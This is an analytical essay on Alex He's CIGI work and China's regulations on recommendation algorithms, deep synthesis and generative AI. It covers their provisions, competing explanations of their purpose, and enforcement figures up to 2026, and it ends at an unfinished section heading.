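# Alex He on China's algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI regulations

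## Alex He's work and the three regulations

China regulates AI through separate rules for separate technologies rather than a single statute. The first rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis" (text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes that software generates or alters) followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads on all three. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, lists newer rules on content labelling, AI ethics and human-like AI services alongside these three.

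Xingqiang (Alex) He is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Before joining CIGI in 2014, he was a senior fellow and associate professor at the Institute of American Studies of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He holds a doctorate in international politics from the academy's graduate school. He specializes in China's political economy, including digital governance, the G20, and the role of domestic politics in foreign economic policy. He approaches AI rules from that background rather than as a lawyer or an engineer.

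Two early CIGI papers covered industry and standards: *China's techno-industrial development* (2021), a study of semiconductors, and *The Digital Silk Road and China's Influence on Standard Setting* (2022). *State-Centric Data Governance in China* (2023), which He wrote alone, comes closest to the AI rules. It covers the data regime, which He says pursues both economic growth and national security at the expense of personal information.

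The rest is mostly co-written. CIGI's *Digital Governance in China* (2023), by He and Robert Fay, then CIGI's managing director of digital economy, summarises a workshop held on 28 November 2022 on data, AI and digital trade. Their *Digital Governance* (2024), also from CIGI, covers a workshop held on 4 December 2023 on technology tensions with China. *Digital Governance in China* (2025), by He, Kalash and Samson, summarises a third workshop, held on 19 November 2024, on generative AI and digital assets. In the summer of 2026, Alex He published a commentary alone, *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

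None of these takes the three regulations as its main subject. Only the first workshop report discusses any of them in detail, with about a page and a half on the recommendation rules. It doesn't cover the deep synthesis rules, which the CAC issued three days before CIGI held the workshop. The December 2023 workshop came less than four months after the generative AI rules took effect, but its report is about export controls and technological rivalry. Alex He and colleagues give existing AI rules one sentence, saying that China has regulated deepfakes, generated content and personal data since 2019. For the deep synthesis and generative AI rules, the closest thing to He's own view is therefore the general argument about data, and applying it to AI is an inference.

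### How to read the workshop reports

In the introduction to the 2022 workshop report, He and Fay caution that the summary does not represent a consensus among the participants or the views of any individual or organisation. The body of the report does not attribute any statement to anyone by name.

The agenda at the back lists four speakers on the AI panel: Zheng Liang of Tsinghua University, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, Anton Malkin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Joshua Meltzer of the Brookings Institution. It gives no titles for their talks, so it doesn't show whose account of the algorithm rules ended up in the report. Alex He is listed as a participant but had no speaking slot, so it would be wrong to introduce a sentence from this passage with "He argues". Presumably someone at the workshop made the point, and He and Fay thought it worth recording.

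The 2024 workshop should be treated the same way. Alex He was not among the five speakers on its AI panel. This time the agenda lists a title for each talk. The journalist Zeyi Yang, for instance, spoke on big technology companies and AI governance.

The 2022 passage also describes a protection for Chinese users that the final law does not spell out. According to CIGI's summary, the rules forbid algorithms from tagging users by ethnicity or religion. An earlier draft did bar "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the regulators removed those words from Article 10 before publishing the final version, as Graham Webster points out in the notes to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation from a Stanford project. The final article still bans using illegal or harmful keywords as user tags. Perhaps the speaker was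 working from the draft.

### The Algorithm Provisions

The CAC, the national market regulator, and the ministries in charge of industry and public security jointly issued the Algorithm Provisions on 31 December 2021. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. Article 2 defines that term broadly, covering personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, the dispatch systems that assign orders to delivery riders, and algorithms that generate or synthesise content. The first of the three regulations, issued eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, therefore already included generative AI in its scope.

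Article 6 requires providers to promote "mainstream" values, a vague duty that leaves the state wide discretion. It also bars them from spreading illegal information or harming national security or the public interest. Other articles cover more ordinary abuses. Providers may not fabricate news (Article 13), fake accounts, likes or comments (Article 14), vary prices unreasonably according to a customer's habits (Article 21), or design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8). A platform that dispatches work must protect its workers' pay and rest (Article 20).

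Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that an algorithm is recommending content, and to give its basic principles and purpose. Article 17 lets users choose results that ignore their personal characteristics, or switch the recommendations off. They can also select or delete the keywords that the service has attached to their profile. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give them an explanation. Article 22 gives users a channel for complaints.

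Filing and security assessment apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Roughly, these are services that could sway opinion or get people to act together, but the Provisions don't define the phrase. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must enter its details in the CAC's algorithm registry: its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The regulator then has thirty working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry, or to refuse and explain why. The provider must display the number in its app or on its website, and must update the entry within ten working days of any change.

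The only criterion in Article 25 is that the documents be complete, so on paper, filing is a notification after launch and not a licence. Separately, Article 27 requires the provider to conduct a security assessment under "relevant State regulations", and Article 28 empowers the CAC and the other departments to conduct their own, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

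The second regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022), is dated 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. The industry and public security ministries approved it, but the market regulator, which had co-signed the first regulation, did not take part. Article 23 defines deep synthesis to cover a range from question-and-answer dialogue and music generation to face swaps and 3D reconstruction, according to the English text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

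The deep synthesis rules impose duties on more parties than the Algorithm Provisions do. They bind the companies that run a service, "technical supporters" (firms that supply the underlying technology), app stores and users. No organisation or individual may use deep synthesis for illegal content or to harm the national image, and neither providers nor users may make fake news with it (Article 6). Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example by mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish (Article 9). They must also review users' inputs and the resulting outputs (Article 10). App stores must check a service's filing and security assessment (Article 13).

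Article 16 requires the service to put a technical mark on everything it produces or edits, in a way that doesn't interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the output might mislead the public, and lists the cases: dialogue or writing that imitates a person, synthetic voices, generated or altered faces, realistic immersive scenes, and other services that generate or significantly change content. Article 18 bars anyone from removing or hiding either kind of label.

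A company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14), but has no duty beyond that prompt. Article 15 requires a security assessment for these tools, and for tools that generate items or scenes touching on national security or the nation's image, whether or not the service could influence public opinion. The company may do the assessment itself or commission it. The regulation gives users less than the Algorithm Provisions did. Article 12 gives them a channel for appeals and complaints with published time limits, but they have no right to opt out.

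### The Interim Measures and the shared registry

Several ministries and departments issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* explains that, under Article 2, the Measures cover services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within China. They exclude research and development, as well as company and industry uses that do not directly serve the public. Neither earlier regulation has an exemption in those terms.

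Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that providers and users must both adhere to "core socialist values". The draft required both training data and model outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final text only asks providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, which they can do even if their chatbots still make mistakes.

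The two later regulations use the filing procedure in the first. Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers and technical supporters to follow the procedure in the Algorithm Provisions. This cross-reference appears in the translation on CYRILLA, a legal database, but not in AGORA's, so someone who has only AGORA's version could mistake this for a new and separate filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies the same procedure to generative services that meet the public-opinion test, and also requires a security assessment of them. Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions for labels on images and video.

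The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says the first two regulations created and amended the registry, which it says later became a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. The wording of the Algorithm Provisions may understate how demanding the process has become for large models. In their summary of the 2024 workshop, Alex He and colleagues refer to language models that the Chinese government has "approved", a word that fits licensing better than notification.

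### A chatbot under all three

Suppose a company in Shenzhen opens a chatbot to the public. It answers questions, draws pictures on request, and shows each user a feed of other people's pictures, chosen based on that user's past behaviour. The Interim Measures apply because the public receives generated text and images. The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply because Article 23 lists both dialogue and image generation. The Algorithm Provisions apply because the feed is personalised.

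The Deep Synthesis Provisions first apply to a new user at the identity check. They also require the company to screen prompts and answers. When the chatbot generates a picture, the company must add a technical mark to the file, and a visible label as well if the picture is a realistic portrait. The labelling measures of March 2025, translated in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), build on these duties and define their scope by reference to all three regulations. If the user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks to change the face, the company must prompt the user to get the colleague's consent, and must already have assessed the security of the editing tool.

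The feed has its own obligations. The company must give notice that an algorithm is choosing the pictures, provide a way to turn off the personalisation, and let the user delete a profile keyword such as "new parent" or "motorcycles". These rights come from the Algorithm Provisions alone, so a chatbot with no feed would have much less to offer under this head. (Read literally, Article 17 would let users switch off the image generator as well, since Article 2 counts generation as a recommendation technology. They can get the same result by not using it.)

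A chatbot that anyone can question, with a feed that spreads pictures among strangers, very probably has public opinion attributes, though the company has to judge this without a definition. It would then file with the registry through the CAC's system and undergo a security assessment. The form asks for the type of algorithm, so the company would presumably list the feed and the generator as different types. If the company rents its language model from another firm, that firm may count as a technical supporter and have to make its own filing.

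If the company instead keeps the tool for its own staff, Article 2 exempts it from the Interim Measures. The other two regulations have no matching exemption, but both concern the use of technology to provide "internet information services", and a closed office tool is probably not one. It would also be hard to argue that the tool could mobilise society, so the company most likely would not have to make the filing either.

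Some duties could still apply. If the staff make their pictures with an outside supplier's public service, they may not remove the labels before posting the pictures, because Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions binds any organisation or individual. If the company runs a delivery platform and uses an algorithm to assign orders to its riders, Article 20 of the Algorithm Provisions protects the riders' pay and rest, even though customers don't see the software. If the company later puts the same assistant on its website to answer customers' questions, it is serving the public, and the Interim Measures apply again.

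## What the rules are for: control, protection or industrial growth

Alex He (2023) argues that China's data regime serves growth and national security at the expense of personal information. Chinese policy treats data as a "factor of production", an input to the economy like land or labour, and He describes it as the core engine of the digital economy. As evidence of the security aim, he points to strict rules on sending data abroad and storing it at home. Government bodies, meanwhile, have mostly unrestricted access to personal information. China passed a privacy law in 2021, which He traces to the EU's example and to growing complaints at home, but he doesn't find it credible as protection against the state itself. Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, likewise describes China's data strategy as sustained and state-directed.

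The security half of this argument applies easily to AI, since all three regulations single out services that could sway public opinion. The growth half fits the Interim Measures, which devote whole articles to promoting industry, better than it fits the Algorithm Provisions. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) sorts most of the requirements in the Algorithm Provisions into content, user rights and business practices, which leaves few that could be about industrial growth.

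Alex He's argument about personal information fits the AI rules least well. He objects to what the state can see, but the rules mostly govern companies, and in 2022 they gave users new controls over how companies profile them. Still, Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion to Alex He's, that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state.

### Control through undefined terms

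According to CIGI's summary of the 2022 workshop, the Algorithm Provisions increase state control over information and also try hard to protect workers, consumers and minors. The evidence for control is largely in the wording. Article 6 demands "mainstream" values and "positive energy", and no law defines either. The Provisions also don't define "national security" or "the public interest", so almost anything could fall under these terms.

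A sensible company will remove more content under an undefined duty than under a precise ban, because it has to guess what officials might object to later. If it removes too little, it could lose its place in the app stores, whereas removing too much loses it only a few views. Officials can also change what the words mean without changing the law. The workshop summary makes part of this argument, saying that regulators gain discretion and that the state in effect makes big technology companies decide what the public sees. The claim that companies will be overcautious is a plausible inference.

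The history of the news app Toutiao supports it. As Sheehan recounts, the founder of its parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine in December 2016 that the app simply matched users with what interested them and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. A year later, the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Within two days, the app had replaced its default feed of social news with a channel promoting the party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks, and the founder apologised. This was more than three years before the Algorithm Provisions, so a company reading "mainstream values" in 2022 would have had a fair idea what the phrase meant.

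Hine and Floridi (2022) see control as the main purpose of the deep synthesis rules. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, they argue that the draft gave platforms more responsibility for preserving social stability, at a potential cost to online freedoms. They conclude that the Communist Party is prepared to protect itself against the particular threats of new technologies. The identity checks and the clauses on the national image in the final text support their reading, since neither helps someone whose face a stranger has pasted into a video.

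But the rules also require providers to prompt users to seek that person's consent, and concern for stability explains this requirement less well. According to Sheehan, deepfakes caught the authorities' attention in February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The public argued about copyright and likeness rights, and within two months legislators had proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness.

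Vague wording is also limited evidence of what the rules are for. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, consider the duty to spread "positive energy" too vague to enforce. Companies have more guidance than Article 6 alone provides, because a 2019 CAC regulation lists eight kinds of "undesirable" content, followed by a catch-all. And officials can use their discretion to be lenient. The Interim Measures prohibit companies from infringing intellectual property when they train models but don't define infringement, which favours the companies.

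### Where the protections came from

The protection for delivery riders in Article 20 of the Algorithm Provisions is hard to explain as information control. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that a magazine article had led to the provision. In September 2020, *Renwu* published a long investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the food delivery market. Their algorithms had cut delivery times and pay so far that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for better delivery algorithms in July 2021, and the CAC's draft followed in August.

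Other groups also influenced the rules. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only in the final version, after the market regulator joined as a signatory, and Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for it. The term "deep synthesis" comes from a 2020 report by the technology company Tencent, which wanted a less sinister word than "deepfake". This may have backfired, because the regulators also adopted Tencent's much broader definition, which extended the rules to generated text and image enhancement.

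Sheehan's account is better supported than most, because some of it comes from people involved in the drafting. Control is still part of the explanation, though, since Sheehan himself says that worries about online content started both regulations and that the other concerns came later. The state was also willing to protect workers but not to let them organise for that protection. The police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, and arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021, the same year that the CAC wrote riders' rights into its draft.

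Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, give society and business a larger role, arguing that the state, companies and the public produce the rules together. They also object that scholars writing in English tend to treat any policy that benefits Chinese citizens as a way of keeping the regime in power, and to ignore whatever doesn't fit. The objection is fair, because if both repression and consumer protection count as evidence that the regime regulates to stay in power, no regulation could count against that theory.

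Chen and Xu's strongest example is the protection of minors. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to generative AI. The April 2023 draft had applied this duty to all users. Chen and Xu trace it back to limits on online gaming that began in 2005, and they argue that parents wanted such limits. Companies have also imposed their own limits; in 2021 ByteDance put verified users under 14 into a mode that allows forty minutes of use a day and none between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Limits on children's screen time are hard to explain as a way to protect the Communist Party. But Chen and Xu support their claim about parents by citing *China Daily*, a state newspaper, which is weaker evidence than an independent survey.

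Chen and Xu make a similar argument about false content. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers claimed to have received a Chinese pupil's lost homework from a Paris restaurant. Journalists and internet users found no such pupil, and she admitted to staging the story. The police penalised her for spreading rumours, and the major platforms banned her permanently. By one estimate, the ban ended an income of at least 20 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu conclude that platforms enforce honesty more strictly than the law does because users and advertisers dislike fakes.

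Vague legal terms could also explain why a platform bans more than the law requires. The platform may be guessing what officials want rather than pleasing its advertisers, and the ban alone doesn't show which. Chen and Xu also chose examples outside the most sensitive political topics, which they say deserve separate study. Their evidence shows that society and business shape part of the system, but not that they shape the rules on political speech.

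### What changed between April and July 2023

The best evidence that the rules aim at industrial growth is that the final Interim Measures are much less strict than the draft the CAC published three months earlier. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) compares the two versions, and *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) identifies further changes.

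| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (Article 7) | Providers must ensure that data are authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve data quality |
| Outputs (Article 4) | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Scope (Article 2) | Services to "the public", with no definition | Excludes organisations that research, develop or use the technology without serving the public in China |
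| Promotion (Articles 3, 5 and 6) | No equivalent articles | Equal weight for development and security, and support for innovation, shared computing and public training data |
| Illegal outputs (Article 14) | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop and remove the content and report it to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Profiling (Article 11) | No profiling of users from their inputs | No such ban |
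| Penalties (Article 21) | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of service | Suspension, with no fines of its own |

The change to the accuracy requirement matters most. Zhang compares the new duty to a negligence standard, under which a provider is in breach only if it fails to take reasonable steps. No company could have met the draft's standard, because developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is accurate.

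The exemption for research also clarified whether a company that licensed a model only for its own staff was serving "the public", which the draft had left unclear. To promote the industry, Article 3 commits the state to "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and Article 6 encourages home-grown algorithms and chips and the sharing of computing power.

Companies had asked for much of this. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the firms whose comments seem to have influenced the revision. Baidu had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft came out, and Singer and Sheehan report that it lobbied quietly for softer rules. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) found the revised rules much more supportive than expected.

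Zhang bases a theory of strategic leniency on these changes. In China, officials and judges take their cues from policy, so a law can matter as a signal even if it creates few new duties. The Interim Measures largely restate existing law and, in Zhang's view, offer the public little protection. Their main effect was to signal to investors that the crackdown on technology companies, which had wiped out over a trillion dollars of market value, would not extend to AI. The government had good reason to reassure investors in mid-2023, when youth unemployment was above 20 percent and US export controls were limiting the supply of chips. The list of signatories also supports this reading. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final text, and three of them (the science ministry, the industry ministry and the national planning commission) exist partly to promote technology.

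The final text did not loosen every rule, however. It kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" and extended it to users. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 as requiring companies to give inspectors their actual training data and algorithms, where the draft had required only descriptions. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content, even though the user writes the prompt. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023), a law firm's commentary, adds that regulators can still impose fines under other laws.

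Zhang counts the public-opinion test for security assessments as relief for small companies. But ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* warns that the government could read the test very broadly, so the relief may be smaller than it looks.

In *A Red Flag* (2023), the legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Yue Huang read the same Measures as an expression of political caution. That is almost the opposite of Zhang's view, but the two are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the drafters gave way on demands that were expensive or technically impossible while keeping or extending the duties on political content. Zhang accepts this split, describing strict information control alongside friendly treatment of industry. "Leniency" is therefore a poor label for the whole system, and it fits the first two regulations badly, since both date from the crackdown.

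The dropped ban on profiling is the closest parallel in the AI rules to He's argument about personal information, because users again lost some protection for the sake of growth. But the direct beneficiaries were companies, whereas He is mainly concerned with state access to personal data.

### Why China keeps its models open, for now

In his August 2026 article, He applies similar reasoning to open-weight models. He considers what the state gets from being permissive, though he doesn't discuss the three regulations there. He expects China to keep its models open as long as Chinese developers are still catching up with American ones and Chinese companies still find openness useful.

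At present, he thinks both do. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights in the summer of 2026 and acknowledged that it still trailed the leading US models. Openness helps a trailing developer win users abroad and reduces China's dependence on Western platforms. It also suits Chinese diplomacy. At the conference where Moonshot presented K3, China launched an international organisation to promote open-source AI in developing countries. None of its 29 founding signatories is Western.

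Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, makes the commercial argument that a company loses less than it seems to by giving away a model. A competitor can download the weights, but it still needs engineering skill and computing power to run the model cheaply.

If Chinese companies close the gap or take the lead, He expects them to have more reason to protect their weights, staff and intellectual property. He already sees signs of this in reports that China is stopping AI specialists from leaving, in the forced cancellation of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, and in a *Financial Times* report on export controls for the most advanced model weights. These show that the state wants to keep valuable technology at home, but not that it is about to end open releases, and He himself puts the change in the future.

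### Telling the readings apart

Most of these readings can explain most of the rules, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the aims conflict. In one such case, the revision of the Interim Measures, growth took priority over accuracy and privacy, but the political content duties survived. If the CAC ever relaxed those duties because companies found them too expensive, that would weaken Hine and Floridi's reading and strengthen Zhang's. The best evidence for Chen and Xu's reading would be a change that the public wanted but both the state and the large companies opposed. Riders' pay doesn't quite qualify, because the state was already campaigning against the platforms' power.

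Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and favours growth when it feels weak. The first two regulations date from a confident period, when many in the party believed China had largely caught up in AI and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. The Interim Measures came after ChatGPT had shaken that confidence and growth had fallen to about 3 percent. On this account, the leniency Zhang describes was real but temporary. Alex He similarly expects policy on open-weight models to tighten if they succeed, but in order to protect technology rather than to impose stricter ideology.

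The pattern rests on only a few periods, which Singer and Sheehan defined in hindsight. But they also note that since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, China has had both strong technology and a weak economy for the first time since 2017. If China tightens content rules under these conditions, that would suggest control comes first even when the economy needs help. Further concessions to companies would suggest that the leniency of 2023 was more than a reaction to falling behind.

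The pattern of punishments should also help show what the rules are for. If the CAC acts against unfair pricing and the overworking of delivery riders as readily as it acts against political content, the protections are a purpose of the rules in their own right. If it rarely does, they look more like a response to one year of public anger.

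## Enforcement: whether the rules can be applied, and what regulators have done

According to CIGI's summary of the 2022 workshop, the key question about the Algorithm Provisions was whether regulators could implement such ambitious rules at all, since some would be easy to enforce and others would not. The workshop's forecast was that Chinese regulators, who behave "like start-ups" and fail fast and early, would see what worked and then issue updates and supporting rules to define the vaguer terms. A one-party state can move quickly, in the workshop's view, because the government has few other parties to argue with. This forecast is not necessarily Alex He's own.

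### Which duties regulators can check

Most of the duties are simple to classify as easy or hard to enforce, though He and Fay don't do so themselves. An official with a phone can check whether an app displays a filing number and has a switch for personalised recommendations, and whether a generated portrait carries a visible label. Software can check a file for the technical mark.

Even these checks have limits. A switch may exist but do very little, and an inspector would have to compare the feed with it on and off, or examine the system itself, to find out. If a picture has no label, the inspector first has to suspect that software made it, then work out whether the service or a user left the label off.

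Fairness to workers is much harder to check. Article 20 of the Algorithm Provisions protects delivery riders' pay and rest, but a delivery deadline that is reasonable in dry weather may be dangerous in a storm. A regulator would need the company's dispatch records and some standard to compare them with. Unfair pricing is also hard to check. Two customers may pay different prices for the same hotel room because an algorithm has profiled them, or because one had a coupon.

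Compliance with the duty to promote "mainstream" values is just as hard to measure, but the regulator doesn't need to measure it, because a company will probably take down a video if the regulator objects. The vagueness of the rules on delivery riders instead helps the delivery company, which can argue that its deadlines are reasonable.

Lawmakers are now considering a more concrete rule for riders. A draft revision of the road traffic safety law, which the national legislature's standing committee discussed in August 2026, would bar platforms from using algorithms to force or tacitly allow workers to break traffic rules (Zhang and Peng, 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*). A rider running a red light is easier to prove than a deadline being unfair, but someone would still have to link the violation to the algorithm.

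### The dual-track claim and the DiDi fine

CIGI's summary of the 2022 workshop describes China's data governance as "dual-track". The state punishes technology giants severely for data abuses, while its own bodies can collect citizens' information almost freely, even without their consent, because all the key laws contain security exemptions. Alex He argues much the same in his 2023 paper on data. As an example of severe punishment, the summary cites the CAC's 8 billion yuan fine on the ride-hailing company DiDi.

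The DiDi fine, which the CAC announced in July 2022, is poor evidence of how the AI rules are enforced, because it rested on China's cybersecurity and data laws. The Algorithm Provisions had been in force for over four months by then, and DiDi uses algorithms to match drivers with passengers, but the case concerned its handling of data. The Algorithm Provisions couldn't have produced a fine that large anyway, since they cap fines at 100,000 yuan. For a large platform, removal from the app stores is a far more serious threat.

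The claim about state bodies is easier to apply to AI. A police force that buys software to predict protests is not offering the public an internet service, so the three regulations probably don't apply to it. According to the workshop summary, the Communist Party wants such tools, but officials complain that the police and surveillance databases they rely on still aren't linked to each other.

The state does not treat every company severely, either. The same summary mentions local rules in Shenzhen that spare an AI start-up from punishment if a test product goes wrong without threatening national security, the public interest or anyone's safety.

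### How many services have filed

The filing duty has produced the clearest record of compliance. The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in its 20 November notice on generative AI filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier CAC figures appear in Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

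| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

CIGI's summary of the November 2024 workshop puts the number of approved Chinese language models at more than 100. The CAC had already counted 188 by August, though it was counting services, which are not quite the same as models.

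The right-hand column covers applications that call a model another company has already filed. Their providers register with a local CAC office instead of going through the national filing. The Interim Measures don't mention this lighter procedure. The workshop predicted this kind of adjustment, because a full review of every product built on the same model would repeat a lot of work. In September and October 2026, new registrations (224) outnumbered new filings (133).

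In practice, the filing duty is also heavier than the text of the Interim Measures suggests. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which the provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial CAC. A product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing. The CAC's notice counts only the generative filings, so it doesn't show how many recommendation algorithms are in the registry.

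The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025, which suggests that it is not holding the industry back much. But it doesn't report how many applicants it rejected or how long the others waited, so it is hard to tell how close the process is to licensing.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

*China TMT*, the law firm Bird & Bird's update for November and December 2025, describes a marked increase in AI enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC opened a national campaign. Its first phase focused on unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning" (planting bad material in the data that AI systems use). Filing and labelling are the easiest duties for inspectors to check.

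The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), published in July, reports that officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and 26,000 accounts. They had also removed over 6 million pieces of content, 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets.

The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. Some of those products broke other rules, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies skipped the filing, but it suggests that the official lists cover only a small part of what people in China use.

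The CAC relies on other companies for much of this work. Huawei, for instance, added a special check for filings and labels to its app store, which can keep an unfiled app from users without any official looking at it. The CAC also opened a special channel for the public to complain about AI, and its Jiangsu office opened its own.

The second phase dealt with content. By early September, officials and platforms had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include fake disaster scenes, face swaps of public figures, violent cartoons aimed at children, and AI versions of *Journey to the West* with vulgar new plots. In another case, accounts promoted software that runs fake users automatically.

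These totals show a lot of activity, but its effect is hard to judge because nobody knows how much similar content remained online. The CAC also partly masks the names of the accounts and apps. It says that products whose operators refuse to make corrections face warnings, fines, removal or closure, but it doesn't say how many operators it fined or how much they paid.

Riders' pay and unfair pricing do not appear in either announcement. But in November 2024 the CAC and three other government bodies began a separate campaign on recommendation algorithms, which covered price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers. The public record for 2026 contains much more about fake and vulgar content than about these protections.

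The timing partly fits the policy cycle that the Carnegie Endowment describes, in which a crackdown ended in late 2022 and looser rules lasted until early 2025. But the number of filed services also grew faster in 2026 than before. A simple swing from lenient to strict doesn't explain why the CAC policed AI products harder while letting more of them onto the market.

### Political content

Political dissent is also missing from the published cases, although all three regulations restrict it. Companies must deal with political content before their services open, so when their controls work, there is no offending post to punish. The lack of cases therefore doesn't mean the CAC has stopped caring about dissent. According to the second-phase announcement, for example, the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen screen their training text and strictly limit what the models may produce.

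Regulators have made this duty more testable than the phrase "core socialist values" suggests. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by blocking every question about politics.

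Outside observers also see control as built into the design of the systems. Wang describes information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI governance, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) says political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are built and run. According to CIGI's summary of the 2024 workshop, China's AI "safety" rules mainly protect the party and the state.

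The pattern of punishments is an imperfect guide to the purpose of the rules. A count of public cases will understate political control, because so much of it happens before release. It may also understate the protection of workers, if platforms change their dispatch systems after a private warning, but there is less evidence of that.

### Whether the start-up forecast came true

Regulators kept issuing new rules, as the workshop expected. The Interim Measures followed within nine months. The labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, turned the Deep Synthesis Provisions' general duty to label content into detailed instructions for visible labels and hidden marks.

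Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed. Bird & Bird listed them among the CAC's plans in late 2025, and they took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC has moved fast by the standards of most governments, and its list for September and October already includes one such service.

At the time of the 2022 workshop, a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law proposed higher fines. In October 2025, the legislature passed an amendment, effective January 2026, that raised penalties and added an article on AI. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethics rules and safety supervision, but it sets general policy and gives companies few new instructions.

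The other half of the forecast was that later rules would define the vague terms, and this has only partly happened. Labels now have precise specifications, and TC260's tests give companies a target for political content. But in its November 2026 notice, the CAC still tells services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to file or register, and it still doesn't define the phrase, so a company can be unsure whether it has to file even though the filing procedure is now clear.

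The CAC may prefer to keep the definition of public opinion attributes vague, because a precise one would let companies design services that fall just outside it. Precise rules on labels don't create this problem, since a missing label is a violation however precise the rule is. The forecast, by contrast, treats vagueness as an early fault that regulators would repair.

### The missing AI law

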